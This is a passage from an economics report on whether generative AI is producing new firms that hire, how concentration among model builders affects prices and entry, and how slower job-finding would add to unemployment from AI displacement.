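### Can product makers get in anyway?

A product maker can avoid most of these costs by paying a model builder for each use. In November 2024, OpenAI charged $1 for every 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of generated text. A startup could have generated 20,000 customer service replies of 500 tokens each for $100, plus the cost of processing the customers' messages. The price of generated text had fallen by 92 percent in less than 20 months. Product makers' bills haven't necessarily shrunk, because newer products use many more model steps for each task.

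Model builders also can't raise prices freely while good alternatives exist. The most important alternatives are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own or rented computers. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general ability. The lag was six to seven months on tests of hacking skill.

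The most that a closed model's builder can charge is roughly

open model's price + value to the customer of the closed model's better work

If an open model does a job for $10 and a customer would pay $15 more for a closed model's better work, the closed model can't cost more than $25. In July 2026, the typical leading open-weight model was about 15 percent cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest was about 90 percent cheaper, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). The quality difference has narrowed in at least one important market. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two recent Chinese open models can do many of the coding and other multi-step tasks that account for Anthropic's rapid growth.

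This protection depends on companies that could withdraw it. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) notes that all of the open models that drew attention over the previous year came from China, whereas earlier ones were almost always Meta's. If Chinese companies stopped giving away their best models, or if American customers had to stop using them for security reasons, the ceiling on prices would rise. Running an open model also takes chips, so a startup that uses one still depends on the cloud companies.

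In *AI, Entrepreneurialism, and the Next Technological Ecosystem*, Stout and Fruits (2025) use such evidence to argue that concentration among model builders can coexist with a wave of new firms elsewhere. They say a small team can now build in a weekend a working prototype that once would have cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. They also see room for both closed models, which improve performance, and open models, which make experiments cheap.

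Some young AI companies have grown fast. Anthropic was about five years old when investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026. *AI is supercharging the timeline from founding to unicorn status* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from the venture capital firm Accel on 86 startups in Europe and Israel that have reached a $1 billion valuation since 2023. About 20 percent did so within two years of founding, compared with 5 percent before. But that is only about 17 companies, all of them successful, and their valuations reflect investors' enthusiasm as well as sales. An Accel partner also told Nolan that the first company to serve a market well tends to keep it, so the new firms that succeed now may make it harder for later ones to enter.

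Cloud computing offers a precedent. Starting a software company became easier even though a few companies came to dominate the cloud. After Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, software startups no longer had to buy their own servers. Michael Ewens, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf found that venture capitalists responded by making small investments in more startups and abandoning more of them. Funding shifted towards ideas that founders could test quickly and cheaply, and away from complex technologies.

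The cloud precedent is less encouraging for the whole economy. The US entry rate was lower in 2018 than when cloud computing began, and high-tech startup activity didn't regain its level of around 2000. The recession that began in 2007 and slower labor force growth could have hidden a benefit from the cloud. Still, if AI lowers the cost of software startups as the cloud did, their growth may be too small to show in the national entry rate, because most new firms are restaurants, builders, shops and clinics that spend little on computing.

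### Large firms use AI more

Ordinary firms don't need to train a model, but larger ones are more likely to use AI. The Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any part of their work. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averages the six latest surveys available in late October 2026. The approximate figure for the smallest firms comes from Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* and runs to August.

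| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100 to 249 | 33.5% |
| 50 to 99 | 27.9% |
| 20 to 49 | 23.8% |
| 1 to 4 | about 20% |

The gap in AI use between larger and smaller firms has been growing. Between December 2025 and May 2026, use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that the 18 percent of firms using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32 percent of workers.

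Other sources give much higher AI adoption rates than the roughly 25 percent in the latest Census survey. The Ramp spending records that Kharazian used show that 55.9 percent of Ramp's business customers paid for AI in September 2026 (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) misleadingly describes the same series as covering more than half of "all businesses".

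The Census figures compare large and small firms, and most small firms are not new. Suppose a town has 90 old shops, of which 15 percent use AI, and 10 startups, of which 60 percent do. Only 19.5 percent of the town's small firms use AI, even though most of its startups do. Actual startups may also be ahead. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found higher AI use at younger firms and at more productive ones.

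Evidence from before the recent boom suggested that AI helped large firms pull further ahead. Tania Babina and coauthors used résumés and job advertisements to measure how many AI specialists US firms employed in the 2010s. Firms that invested more in AI grew faster in sales and employment, mainly by developing new products. This growth occurred mostly at firms that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated.

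Those firms had to hire specialists to build their own systems, a fixed cost that favors large firms. A system that costs $200,000 to build comes to $200 per employee at a firm with 1,000 workers and $20,000 at a firm with ten. Today both can buy AI subscriptions at the same price per person. A large firm may still gain more from AI if it has better data, or if connecting AI to a firm's own systems takes an expensive project.

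Newer studies don't consistently show that firms that use AI grow faster, and the Ramp and Danish results conflict. About nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on employment over the previous three years. Few firms in the Census Bureau's survey reported any effect either, and Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment* that large and small firms gave similar answers. There is little evidence so far that AI is moving jobs from small firms to large ones.

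### When would concentration reduce hiring elsewhere?

Concentration among model builders could affect hiring at other firms by raising the price of AI. For most firms today, the effect would be small. If an accounting firm with costs of $2 million a year spends $20,000 on AI, a tripling of the price would raise its costs by 2 percent. If AI grew to 30 percent of its costs, the same price rise would raise its total costs by 60 percent, and the firm might have to shrink.

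High prices could also slow displacement, because they make people cheaper by comparison. But a monopolist would want to charge slightly less than the workers it replaces. Suppose a task costs $50 in wages, and AI can do it for $5. If several builders compete, the price of AI falls to around $5 and the employer saves $45, much of which may reach customers through lower prices. If there is only one builder, it can charge $45. The employer still replaces the worker, to save $5, but its prices barely fall and it gains few new customers. Jobs disappear as before, without the extra sales that could have led to new hiring. (The builder's profit would create some jobs, for instance in building data centers.)

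A builder could charge that much only if open-weight models and rival companies fell far behind. Korinek and Vipra describe how this might happen when a company uses the best internal model to speed up its own research, which widens its lead. If the lead grew faster than rivals could copy it, one company might dominate. The four-month lag of open-weight models doesn't show this happening yet, but it compares only released models, so it wouldn't reflect any lead from unreleased ones.

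Unequal access could have a similar effect even at low prices. OpenAI gave a few companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4. In June 2026, the US government cleared Anthropic's Mythos 5 for more than 100 institutions, including major companies, while the version meant for the public remained blocked, according to Nolan. A short delay in getting access probably matters little to a dental clinic, but it could matter a good deal to a cybersecurity startup whose larger rivals already have it.

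Model builders could also take over their customers' markets. They already sell coding tools that compete with those of startups using their models. Suppose a builder won $1 billion of sales from firms with revenue of $200,000 per employee. Those firms would lose 5,000 jobs, and the builder would add about 70 if its revenue per employee matched Anthropic's. The net loss would be smaller if customers paid less for the service and spent the savings elsewhere.

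Whether a dominant supplier leaves room for new firms depends heavily on the terms of access. Stout and Fruits give two examples from the period when AT&T dominated the telephone business. A 1956 legal settlement made AT&T license its patents to anyone who paid reasonable royalties, and many new semiconductor firms followed. But until 1968, AT&T could forbid customers to attach other companies' devices to its telephone network, which kept out businesses that might have sold answering machines and early modems.

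## Is AI producing new firms, and do they hire?

New firms have been forming faster in industries where AI can do more of the work, according to several studies of the United States and China. These firms also tend to start with fewer employees. It is much less certain that they have added jobs overall, and there is little sign that they hire the people AI displaces.

The studies are about generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. Most compare industries with high and low AI exposure before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

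### How much has entry risen?

In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) report one of the largest US estimates. After 2022, the number of new firms rose about 20 percent more in the half of industries more exposed to AI than in the less exposed half. They measured each industry's exposure using the tasks people gave Anthropic's chatbot Claude in December 2024 and the occupations the industry employs. They counted new single-location firms in 286 industries from 2020 to 2024, using records from the business data company Data Axle.

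The estimate is imprecise, and at the usual level of confidence the true figure could be anywhere from 4 to 47 percent. It also gives every industry equal weight and adds one to each count so that industries with no new firms can stay in the sample. As a result, an industry that goes from no new firms to one affects the average as much as an industry that goes from 100 to 201. The 20 percent therefore describes a typical exposed industry, and the increase in the total number of firms could be quite different.

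Many of the industries classed as exposed also use little AI. The cutoff is a score of about 0.4 percent, and half of the industries above it score less than 0.8 percent, while the most exposed, such as software, score more than 10 percent. It would be surprising if AI had raised firm entry by a fifth in industries that barely use it.

The effect is smaller in Census Bureau data. In the more exposed half of about 20 broad sectors, business applications rose 3.8 percent more than in the other half, and the Bureau's projections of future employers rose 5.6 percent more. These broad sectors mix exposed and unexposed industries, which may hide part of the effect.

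None of these comparisons can show how many firms AI has added to the economy. If exposed and unexposed industries each had 100 startups a year, and nine founders who would have opened cafés started software companies instead, the exposed industries would have 109 startups and the others 91. That is a gap of 20 percent, but the total would still be 200.

Another approach is to measure how much AI helps people start businesses. Marchesi and Tang, in *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?*, found more new firms in industries exposed to AI, but their data ended in the third quarter of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. The later *When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* (2026) uses language models to read business guides and case studies and score how well AI can support a founder's early tasks in each industry. It then checks the scores against a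 survey of 582 new entrepreneurs. Firm formation rose by more than 10 percent in industries where AI could help more. The increase was concentrated where founders must experiment to learn whether a business will work, which suggests that AI lowered the cost of experimenting. The paper found no evidence that AI helped by filling gaps in founders' skills.

*AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studies more than 12 million firms registered in China from 2021 to 2024. It divides the country into 166,156 cells of about five square kilometers and compares cells where somebody filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019 with other cells in the same city. After ChatGPT's release, each cell with AI patents gained, on average, about five more new firms a quarter than the others. That adds up to about 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6 percent of all new firms in China. All of the increase came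 from firms with registered capital below 1 million yuan, while the number of larger new firms fell. First-time founders also became more common.

Only 6 percent of the cells had any AI patents. Chen, who discussed the study at a conference, asked whether the patents mark places that were already centers of innovation. Cai and colleagues found no comparable rise in cells with many patents of other kinds, which is some evidence against that explanation. Chen replied that the comparison group should be as small and select as the AI cells. The study also counts registrations, and a registered firm may employ only its founder.

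### Is AI the cause?

Industries exposed to AI differ from others in ways that could each have led more people to start firms after the pandemic. Accountants, consultants and programmers, for example, can work from home, need little equipment, and can easily start a business on the side.

*Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (Gallacher, 2026), a preliminary paper, examines these problems using a different measure of exposure, which compares what AI can do with the abilities each occupation requires. Sector scores run from about −2 for agriculture to 2 for finance. Between October 2022 and March 2026, business applications rose 46 percent in professional services, which is highly exposed, and 7 percent in construction, which is not. Across 19 sectors, each additional point of exposure was associated with about 15 percentage points more growth in applications. There are exceptions, such as finance,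 the most exposed sector, where applications grew by only 7 percent.

The relationship between AI exposure and business applications is weaker in finer data. Across 83 industries, it is close to zero and statistically insignificant when each industry counts equally. It becomes significant only when industries with more applications count for more, so the result depends on a few large industries. The average effect over the period since ChatGPT's release is also insignificant. Gallacher attributes this to timing, because applications in exposed sectors rose briefly ahead of those in other sectors in early 2023, lost that lead, and then pulled steadily ahead from spring 2024.

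Remote work is the hardest rival explanation to rule out. Across the 19 sectors, the share of jobs that people can do from home has a correlation of 0.91 with AI exposure, where 1 would be a perfect match. When Gallacher included both measures in the analysis of more narrowly defined industries, remote work accounted for the growth in applications and AI exposure had no clear effect. Gallacher replies that the two are one characteristic, since AI mostly helps with tasks done on computers, which people can do from anywhere. If so, differences between industries can't show which of the two caused the growth.

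The timing is better evidence for AI. The shift to remote work happened in 2020, whereas the lasting gap between the broad sectors opened in 2024, when AI systems were becoming able to carry out multi-step tasks. But in the more detailed industry data, exposed industries already had relatively more applications during the pandemic, so something besides AI contributed, at least then. Bena and colleagues found that their result was not only a rebound in industries with many closures in 2020 and 2021, but that check doesn't address remote work.

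More direct evidence comes from what the new firms do. Bena and colleagues used AI tools to search the websites and public statements of startups listed by Crunchbase, a database of companies that may attract investors. Where there was enough information to judge, 43 percent of those founded in 2023 or later sold products that depend on generative AI. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, also describe research by economists who identified AI businesses from the text of applications to the Census Bureau. The number of these applications jumped in 2023, and they were more likely than others to lead to a business with employees. AI has clearly created some new companies, then. (Nearly all of the startups selling AI products depend on other companies' models.)

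Business applications with planned wages, the kind most informative about jobs for displaced workers, have fallen since October 2022, though less in sectors more exposed to AI. Gallacher's estimates imply a fall of about 28 percent in a sector of average exposure and about 5 percent in finance. The trend line doesn't predict an increase in any sector. AI may be slowing the decline, but its link with the growth in total applications is probably due in large part to people who plan to work alone.

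A study by José Carreño seems to contradict this. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI May Boost Consumer Benefits Through Increased Entrepreneurship and Competition*, Carreño found that business formation in highly exposed sectors was about 9 percentage points higher in 2025 than its pre-pandemic trend predicted. The number of applicants with a date for starting payroll also grew rapidly. These results and the earlier one can both be right if planned-wage applications were already falling before the pandemic, since they could then be above their old trend and still lower than in 2022.

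Carreño also found that prices have risen more slowly in exposed industries, as one would expect if new firms were increasing competition. Lower prices could help displaced workers indirectly, because customers who save money on accounting can spend it on something else. But the difference in prices appeared around 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so cheaper AI can't have started it. Supply shortages explain part of it. The difference widened in 2025, when AI is a more plausible cause.

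### How much smaller are the new firms?

Bena and colleagues matched 42,537 Crunchbase startups with their employees' LinkedIn profiles to measure the startups' size. The average startup had 4.6 employees at the end of its founding year. After 2022, startups in categories more exposed to AI had about 1.1 fewer employees than otherwise expected, a drop of nearly a quarter. The drop is 21 percent after adjusting for differences between categories.

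The lost positions were not mainly ones that AI can do. The table breaks down the decline by how much people use AI for each occupation's tasks.

| Occupations | Change in employees per startup |
|---|---|
| High AI use, such as software development | +0.07 |
| Medium AI use | −0.29 |
| Low AI use | −0.89 |
| All | −1.11 |

One reason may be that small firms built around software need fewer managers. The shares of startup jobs held by chief executives, marketing managers and operations managers fell the most, while software developers' share rose from 6.6 to 11.3 percent. Bena and colleagues describe AI as creating startup jobs in the occupations most exposed to it. But the increase per startup is tiny, and it is statistically indistinguishable from zero after accounting for differences between categories. Total employment in these occupations would rise mainly because there are more startups.

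Payroll records show a smaller change. *Leaner Startups, More Founders* (Bowen 2026) used data from Gusto, a payroll company with more than 500,000 small and medium-sized clients. In information and professional services, firms that started in 2024 had about 6 percent fewer employees after a year than firms that started in 2023. The difference was 16 percent in the San Francisco Bay Area and around 10 percent in other technology hubs such as New York and Seattle. Outside the hubs, and in other industries, firm size did not change.

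Bowen argues that AI is the most likely cause because borrowing was getting cheaper, which should have helped the later group hire more. But the study compares only two years, both after ChatGPT's release, and a slump in technology hiring would also have affected mainly these industries and cities. The gap between the two estimates, 6 percent and nearly 25 percent, isn't surprising, since they cover different firms and Gusto's earlier group may already have used AI.

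### Do the jobs add up?

Bena and colleagues report a 7 percent rise in employment at new firms, although a 20 percent rise in entry and a 25 percent fall in the size of new firms would imply a drop of about 10 percent (1.20 × 0.75 = 0.90). The results differ because the 20, 25 and 7 percent figures come from three different sets of firms.

| Data | Firms covered | Change in more exposed industries, relative to others |
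|---|---|---|
| Data Axle | New single-location firms of all kinds | About 20% more firms |
| Crunchbase and LinkedIn | Startups, mostly in technology | Nearly 25% fewer employees per firm |
| Census Bureau workforce records | All employers in their first two years | 7% more employees in total |

The 25 percent fall in size applies to a special group of technology startups, so multiplying it by the 20 percent rise, which covers every kind of new firm, would be misleading. If the first and third figures are both right, new firms as a whole became only about 11 percent smaller. That could happen without any would-be employer cutting its plans, if the additional firms were small. For example, if 20 firms with two employees each join 100 firms with five, jobs rise by 8 percent and the average size falls by 10 percent. In the Data Axle records, the whole increase came from firms that were small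 for their industry.

Location may also help explain it. In the same records, entry in exposed industries rose only outside California, Massachusetts and New York, the three states with the most venture capital. Firms in Gusto's data shrank only in the technology hubs. If both patterns hold, AI would have added startup jobs in most of the country and removed some from the hubs. That would be fairly good news for displaced workers in places with few startups, who move less readily than economists usually assume.

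The 7 percent estimate is the weakest of the three, with a plausible range from a fall of 1 percent to a rise of 17 percent. Employment at older firms in the same industries also rose, by an estimated 3.4 percent, but that figure is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The data therefore don't clearly show that young firms did better than old ones. Average pay at the young firms rose by about 5 percent, which could reflect stronger demand for workers or a shift towards better-paid occupations.

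Even if the 7 percent estimate is right, the gain is small compared with the whole labor market. New firms added 1.9 million jobs a year from 2022 to 2024. If half of those were in exposed industries, a 7 percent gain would be about 65,000 jobs a year. That is close to the roughly 60,000 layoffs a year that companies attribute to AI, but only 4 percent of one month's layoffs and discharges.

*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of the mismatch by measuring entry and employment in one dataset. It uses Crunchbase and a similar database, PitchBook, to compare 8,665 markets, each an industry in one state, from 2021 to early 2025. After ChatGPT's release, the number of new startups rose by about 6 percent more in exposed markets than in others, and employment at new startups by about 5 percent more. New startups were on average 7 percent smaller.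 These figures aren't fully consistent either, since 6 percent more startups, each 7 percent smaller, would employ slightly fewer people in total. This is probably because the estimate of average size leaves out every market and quarter in which no startup began.

Total startup employment in the exposed markets fell by 0.6 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gupta and colleagues conclude that new startups largely made up for job losses at existing ones. Their published averages allow a rough check. Before ChatGPT, a typical market had about 65 startup jobs, 5 of them at startups less than a year old. Employment at these young startups rose by 5 to 6 percent, or about 0.3 jobs per market, while total startup employment fell by about 0.4 jobs. Older startups therefore lost about 0.7 jobs, and startups in their first year replaced roughly 40 percent of that loss. New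 firms' full contribution is larger, because a startup founded in 2023 counts as an older one by 2025. The total also stayed near zero partly because the loss at older startups was small.

Data on all private employers show no effect from AI exposure. Esposito and Zhang, who work at the AI company micro1, followed jobs at opening and continuing establishments in 72 industries up to the first quarter of 2026. Since late 2022, industries more exposed to AI have gained no more jobs from openings than similar but less exposed industries, and have lost no more jobs at continuing establishments. The openings include new branches of old firms, so a small rise in jobs at startups might not show up in the data.

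Esposito and Zhang's model predicts this result if businesses adopt AI gradually over about seven years, because paid hours would then never fall more than a quarter of a percent below their normal path. They point out that we would see the same result if AI had no effect on payrolls. So far, the rise in entry shows up mostly in applications, registrations and business directories, and barely in payrolls.

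### Are the same people being rehired?

As after the China shock, a net change of zero can hide a lot of harm if the new jobs go to different people.

Gupta and colleagues studied a main sample of 94,789 startups founded between 2018 and 2021, with an average of 11 employees. They used employees' online résumés to calculate the share of each firm's tasks, as they stood just before ChatGPT's release, that AI could do. After the release, employment fell by nearly 8 percent at a fully exposed startup relative to one with no exposure. Few startups come close to full exposure, though. At the median startup, AI could do about 40 percent of tasks, and employment fell by 3.1 percent by the same comparison.

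Startups shrank mainly because more people left, whereas established employers have mostly hired less. In the first quarters after ChatGPT's release, startups cut mainly junior staff and people doing tasks such as coding and analysis. Founders who had studied computer science or worked as programmers cut several times more deeply than others. The result held when Gupta and colleagues accounted for how many of each startup's jobs could be done remotely or from abroad.

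Young firms also cut employment more than older ones. In a broader comparison of 464,877 firms, full exposure reduced employment by about 12 percent at firms up to five years old and 4 percent at firms six to ten years old, and had almost no effect at the oldest firms. Young firms may be unusually likely to hire displaced workers, but in this case they seem to have displaced workers too.

The next table shows what happened to the additional people who left exposed startups. Each figure is Gupta and colleagues' estimate for that outcome divided by their estimate of the total increase in departures.

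| Outcome | Per 100 additional departures |
|---|---|
| Out of work for at least six months | 46 |
| Out of work for at least a year | 19 |
| Next job paid less | 86 |
| Founded a firm | 6 |

The figures for a year out of work and for founding a firm are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. LinkedIn users may also take months to add a new job to their profiles, and some may freelance without listing it. The pay figures are predicted from job title, seniority, employer and place, so they can't show whether a person negotiated a good salary. Still, the pattern looks like involuntary job loss, since people who leave by choice usually have something better to go to.

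No study has followed individuals in enough detail to show whether new startups hire the people who leave shrinking ones, but indirect evidence suggests that most go elsewhere. People who left exposed startups moved towards occupations where AI can do less, whereas new startups' jobs have shifted towards occupations where people use AI more. The two studies measure exposure differently, so the contrast isn't exact. The share of managers and other senior staff among all startup employees also rose by about half a percentage point in exposed markets, which would not have happened if new startups had simply hired the juniors whom older ones let go.

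A software developer with several years' experience probably has a better chance of moving from a shrinking startup to a new one than a junior analyst or customer service agent does. Bena and colleagues think experience matters enough that new graduates may need training programs to benefit from the new firms.

Displaced workers also don't seem to be starting most of the new firms. Founders in exposed industries became more likely to come from fast-growing employers, but no more likely to come from fast-shrinking ones. They were also no more likely to take a pay cut when they started their firm. Bena and colleagues conclude that these founders were pursuing opportunities rather than responding to job loss.

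That conclusion is plausible, but the test is indirect. Growing companies also dismiss people, and a founder dismissed by one would still count as coming from a growing employer. Bena and colleagues also had founders' profiles for only about a third of the startups, and people who start a small business after losing an office job may never appear in Crunchbase. They cite a separate study, limited to the technology sector, in which AI may have pushed displaced people into starting firms. Self-employment could therefore absorb more displaced workers than these data show, though people who work alone don't create jobs for others.

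### Will the new firms grow?

A startup's value to job seekers depends heavily on what happens after its first year. Firms that begin with fewer employees would need to grow faster than earlier startups did to provide as many jobs per firm in the long run.

*When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* reports that firms formed after ChatGPT's release in industries well suited to AI were more likely to survive, grew faster and attracted more educated workers. This is encouraging for total employment, but less so for displaced workers without degrees. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, found that existing startups with high exposure to AI became more likely to rank in the top fifth by sales and to raise venture capital, while employing fewer people. If new firms follow the same path, strong sales will no longer be a reliable sign of hiring.

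Venture capital firms that specialized in markets exposed to AI made about 8 percent more first investments after ChatGPT's release, but each was about 12 percent smaller, so the total hardly changed. Investors did much the same when cloud computing made startups cheaper to launch. Many small investments could eventually produce a few large employers, but many of the startups could close before then.

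Esposito and Zhang use the spread of computers to gauge how long this could take. They compared industries by the share of jobs involving tasks that 1980s automation patents targeted. By 1982, firms that already existed in 1977 had lost more jobs in the more exposed industries. For each standard deviation of exposure, the extra loss was about 5 percent of the industry's 1978 employment, while newer firms had added less than 1 percent. By 1998, the estimates were 9 percent lost at the older firms and 6 percent added at the newer ones.

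The sequence would be consistent with optimism over a two-decade horizon, but by 1998 the uncertainty in both estimates was larger than the estimates themselves. The earlier technology also needed people to program and operate it, whereas an AI company founded today may be able to grow while using its own product for much of that work.

The evidence needed to tell whether AI is producing new firms that hire doesn't exist yet. Gallacher notes that economists will need the Census Bureau's confidential business records to see how many recent applicants became employers, how long they survived and how many people they hired. Even a firm that opened soon after ChatGPT's release won't be five years old until late 2027, and firms that started in 2024, when exposed sectors' lead became persistent, won't be until 2029.

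## How much would slower absorption add to unemployment?

Unemployment holds steady when as many people find jobs each month as lose them. Write *s* for the share of employed people who lose their jobs in a month, *f* for the job-finding rate and *u* for the unemployment rate. The losers are then *s*(1 − *u*) of the labor force and the finders are *fu*. Setting the two equal gives

*u* = *s* / (*s* + *f*)

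Economists call this steady-state unemployment, the level at which unemployment would settle if both rates stayed the same.

A labor force of 10,000 with 4 percent unemployment, close to the US rate in November 2026, has 400 unemployed people. If *f* is 25 percent, 100 of them find work each month. Unemployment stays level if 100 of the 9,600 employed people lose their jobs each month, which makes *s* 1.04 percent.

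Now suppose AI displaces an extra 0.1 percent of workers a month, or about 164,000 Americans. This rate is an assumption, but it is not far above the 125,000 a month implied by Goldman's ten-year forecast. Unemployment rises to 4.37 percent, with most of the rise in the first six months. The table repeats the calculation for an economy that hires more slowly.

| Job-loss rate before the shock | Job-finding rate | Unemployment before the shock | Unemployment after it | Added by the shock (points) |
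|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04% | 25% | 4.00% | 4.37% | 0.37 |
| 1.04% | 20% | 4.95% | 5.40% | 0.45 |
| 0.83% | 20% | 4.00% | 4.46% | 0.46 |

In the second row, slower hiring raises unemployment by 0.95 percentage points before AI displaces anyone, more than twice as much as the shock does. A fall in the job-finding rate from 25 percent to 22.8 percent would raise unemployment as much as the shock.

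The third row is closer to the United States, where job loss has slowed along with hiring. Both rates are a fifth lower than in the first row, so unemployment starts at the same 4 percent. The shock then raises unemployment by 0.46 points instead of 0.37. The dynamism hypothesis concerns this extra 0.09 points, or about 155,000 people.

Mass unemployment would require much larger changes. With the job-finding rate *f* at 25 percent, AI would have to displace about 1.7 percent of workers a month to raise unemployment to 10 percent, the low end of Dario Amodei's forecast. That is roughly 2.7 million people a month, compared with the 1.6 million whom US employers now lay off or discharge for all reasons. Unemployment would also reach 10 percent with no extra job loss if *f* fell to about 9 percent.

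### If displaced workers search for longer

So far the calculation assumes that displaced workers find jobs as fast as other unemployed people. How many are still jobless after a year depends heavily on their rate:

- At 25 percent a month, 3 percent are still jobless.
- At 20 percent, 7 percent are.
- At 10 percent, 28 percent are.

The lower job-finding rates may be more accurate. In *Worker Displacement*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) found that 19.3 percent of people displaced from 2023 through 2025 were unemployed in January 2026. If the job losses were spread evenly over the three years and 25 percent of those still unemployed found work each month, about 10 percent would have been unemployed. A steady rate of about 13 percent would match the actual figure, but that rate is probably too low, because some of the unemployed had found a job and lost it again, and people surveyed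 tend to forget older job losses.

If displaced workers find jobs at a rate of 13 percent a month while the rate for other unemployed people stays at 25 percent, the AI shock adds 0.70 percentage points to the unemployment rate. If the rate for displaced workers is 10 percent, the shock adds 0.91 points.

A single job-finding rate also understates how many people stay jobless for a long time. Suppose that 80 of 100 displaced workers find jobs at a rate of 30 percent a month and the other 20 at 5 percent. The average rate at the start is 25 percent, but 12 people are still jobless after a year, compared with 3 if everyone found jobs at 25 percent a month. With a uniform monthly rate of 25 percent, about 17 percent of unemployed people would have been searching for 27 weeks or more, but the actual share in October was 27.6 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment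 Situation* (2026).

### With current official rates

The illustrative job-finding rate is close to the real one. From June to September 2026, between 24 and 26 percent of unemployed people had jobs a month later, and 0.8 to 1.0 percent of employed people had become unemployed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The averages are 24.8 and 0.89 percent.

With those averages, the formula gives an unemployment rate of 3.5 percent, well below the actual 4.1 or 4.2. The formula ignores people outside the labor force, who neither have a job nor are looking for one. About 1.9 million of them start looking each month without finding work at once, more than the 1.5 million people who go from a job to unemployment. About 1.6 million unemployed people stop looking each month.

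A fuller calculation moves people among all three groups at the average rates for those months. It puts steady-state unemployment at 4.1 percent and the share of the population in work at 59.3 percent, both matching the October figures. The next table compares the effects of the same shock. "Slower hiring" means a fifth fewer unemployed people find jobs each month.

| Points added to unemployment | Simple formula, illustrative rates | Three groups, official rates |
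|---|---|---|
| AI shock alone | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Slower hiring alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| AI shock when hiring is already slower | 0.45 | 0.25 |

In this version, some people stop looking for work and are no longer counted as unemployed, so both effects shrink by around 40 percent, though slower hiring still matters more than the shock. Employment eventually falls by about 1.1 million, but only about 350,000 of those people count as unemployed, and the rest have left the labor force. This version probably exaggerates how many would leave, because it assumes that displaced workers give up as readily as other unemployed people, including students who look for work only occasionally. In the January survey, about 40 percent of the displaced workers without jobs had left the labor force.

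Recent US experience fits the finding that hiring matters more. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago uses the simple formula to track unemployment twice a month, and the result closely follows the official rate. *The Chicago Fed Labor Market Indicators* (Brave, Henken and colleagues, 2026) uses it to attribute almost 80 percent of the rise in unemployment between early 2023 and March 2026 to a lower job-finding rate, which here counts people who leave the labor force as well as those who find jobs. The breakdown doesn't explain why this rate fell, and a decline in dynamism that began decades earlier is not an obvious reason for a change since 2023.

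### How much could dynamism change the job-finding rate?

Nobody has measured this, so the drop from 25 percent to 20 is an assumption, and the most important one in the calculation. Davis and Haltiwanger found no strong trend in how fast people left unemployment before 2007, which suggests that the effect is small in ordinary times.

The German hiring records give rough limits. If young firms do 30 percent of the hiring, as they did for workers from closed plants, and their hiring halves with no other firms making up the loss, the job-finding rate falls from 25 percent to 21.25 percent. Unemployment rises by 0.67 points, and the AI shock then adds 0.43 points. If incumbents make up two-thirds of the loss, the job-finding rate falls only to 23.75 percent, unemployment rises by 0.20 points, and the shock adds 0.38 points. Even in the first case, slower hiring makes the shock only 0.06 points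 worse, or about 100,000 people.

These figures could be too low, because they assume that hiring grows in step with the number of job seekers, and it may not. In *BLS Jobs Report Recap (October)* (2026), Berger distinguishes the hiring rate, which divides hires by the number of employed people, from the job-finding rate, which divides them by the number of people who want jobs. For several years the hiring rate was stable while the job-finding rate fell, because more people were competing for the same openings. Job finding began to improve in the autumn of 2026 as the number of job seekers shrank.

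An AI labor shock would add job seekers. Suppose the number of openings stays fixed, and 10 percent more job seekers lead to only about 5 percent more hires. The shock of 0.1 percent a month then adds 0.73 percentage points to the unemployment rate instead of 0.37, and the job-finding rate falls to 23 percent even if dynamism doesn't change. If new or existing firms respond to the larger supply of workers by opening more positions, the increase in unemployment moves back towards 0.37 points. Dynamism's effect on that response could matter more than its effect on hiring in normal times, and it is even harder to measure.

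### What the unemployment rate leaves out

The formula counts a worker as successfully reemployed even if the new job is much worse. When the monthly job-finding rate falls from 25 percent to 20, the average search lasts five months instead of four, which costs one more month's pay. A 16 percent drop in earnings that lasts five years, like that of displaced workers in Washington State, costs nearly ten months' pay.

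The formula also leaves out people who never get a first job. In September 2026, 4.6 million people went from outside the labor force into jobs, compared with 1.9 million who came from unemployment. If firms use AI instead of hiring beginners, the flow from outside the labor force shrinks, but *s* doesn't change because nobody has lost a job. A graduate who can't find an opening and enrolls in another degree isn't counted as unemployed. In October, 6.0 million people outside the labor force said they wanted a job, while 7.1 million were officially unemployed.

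Changes in population can also hide weak hiring. Wolfers (2026), in *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?*, suggests that a shrinking population may explain why unemployment fell in November while employers cut jobs, although the labor force still grew over the year. Wolfers found only one other quarter since 2000 in which job growth was as weak and unemployment fell.

### Why the market might automate too fast

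Slow absorption may also affect how quickly firms should automate. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) models an economy in which displaced workers move slowly into other work and can borrow only a limited amount in the meantime. Firms in the model automate too much, even by the standard of a government that cares only about efficiency and not about redistributing income.

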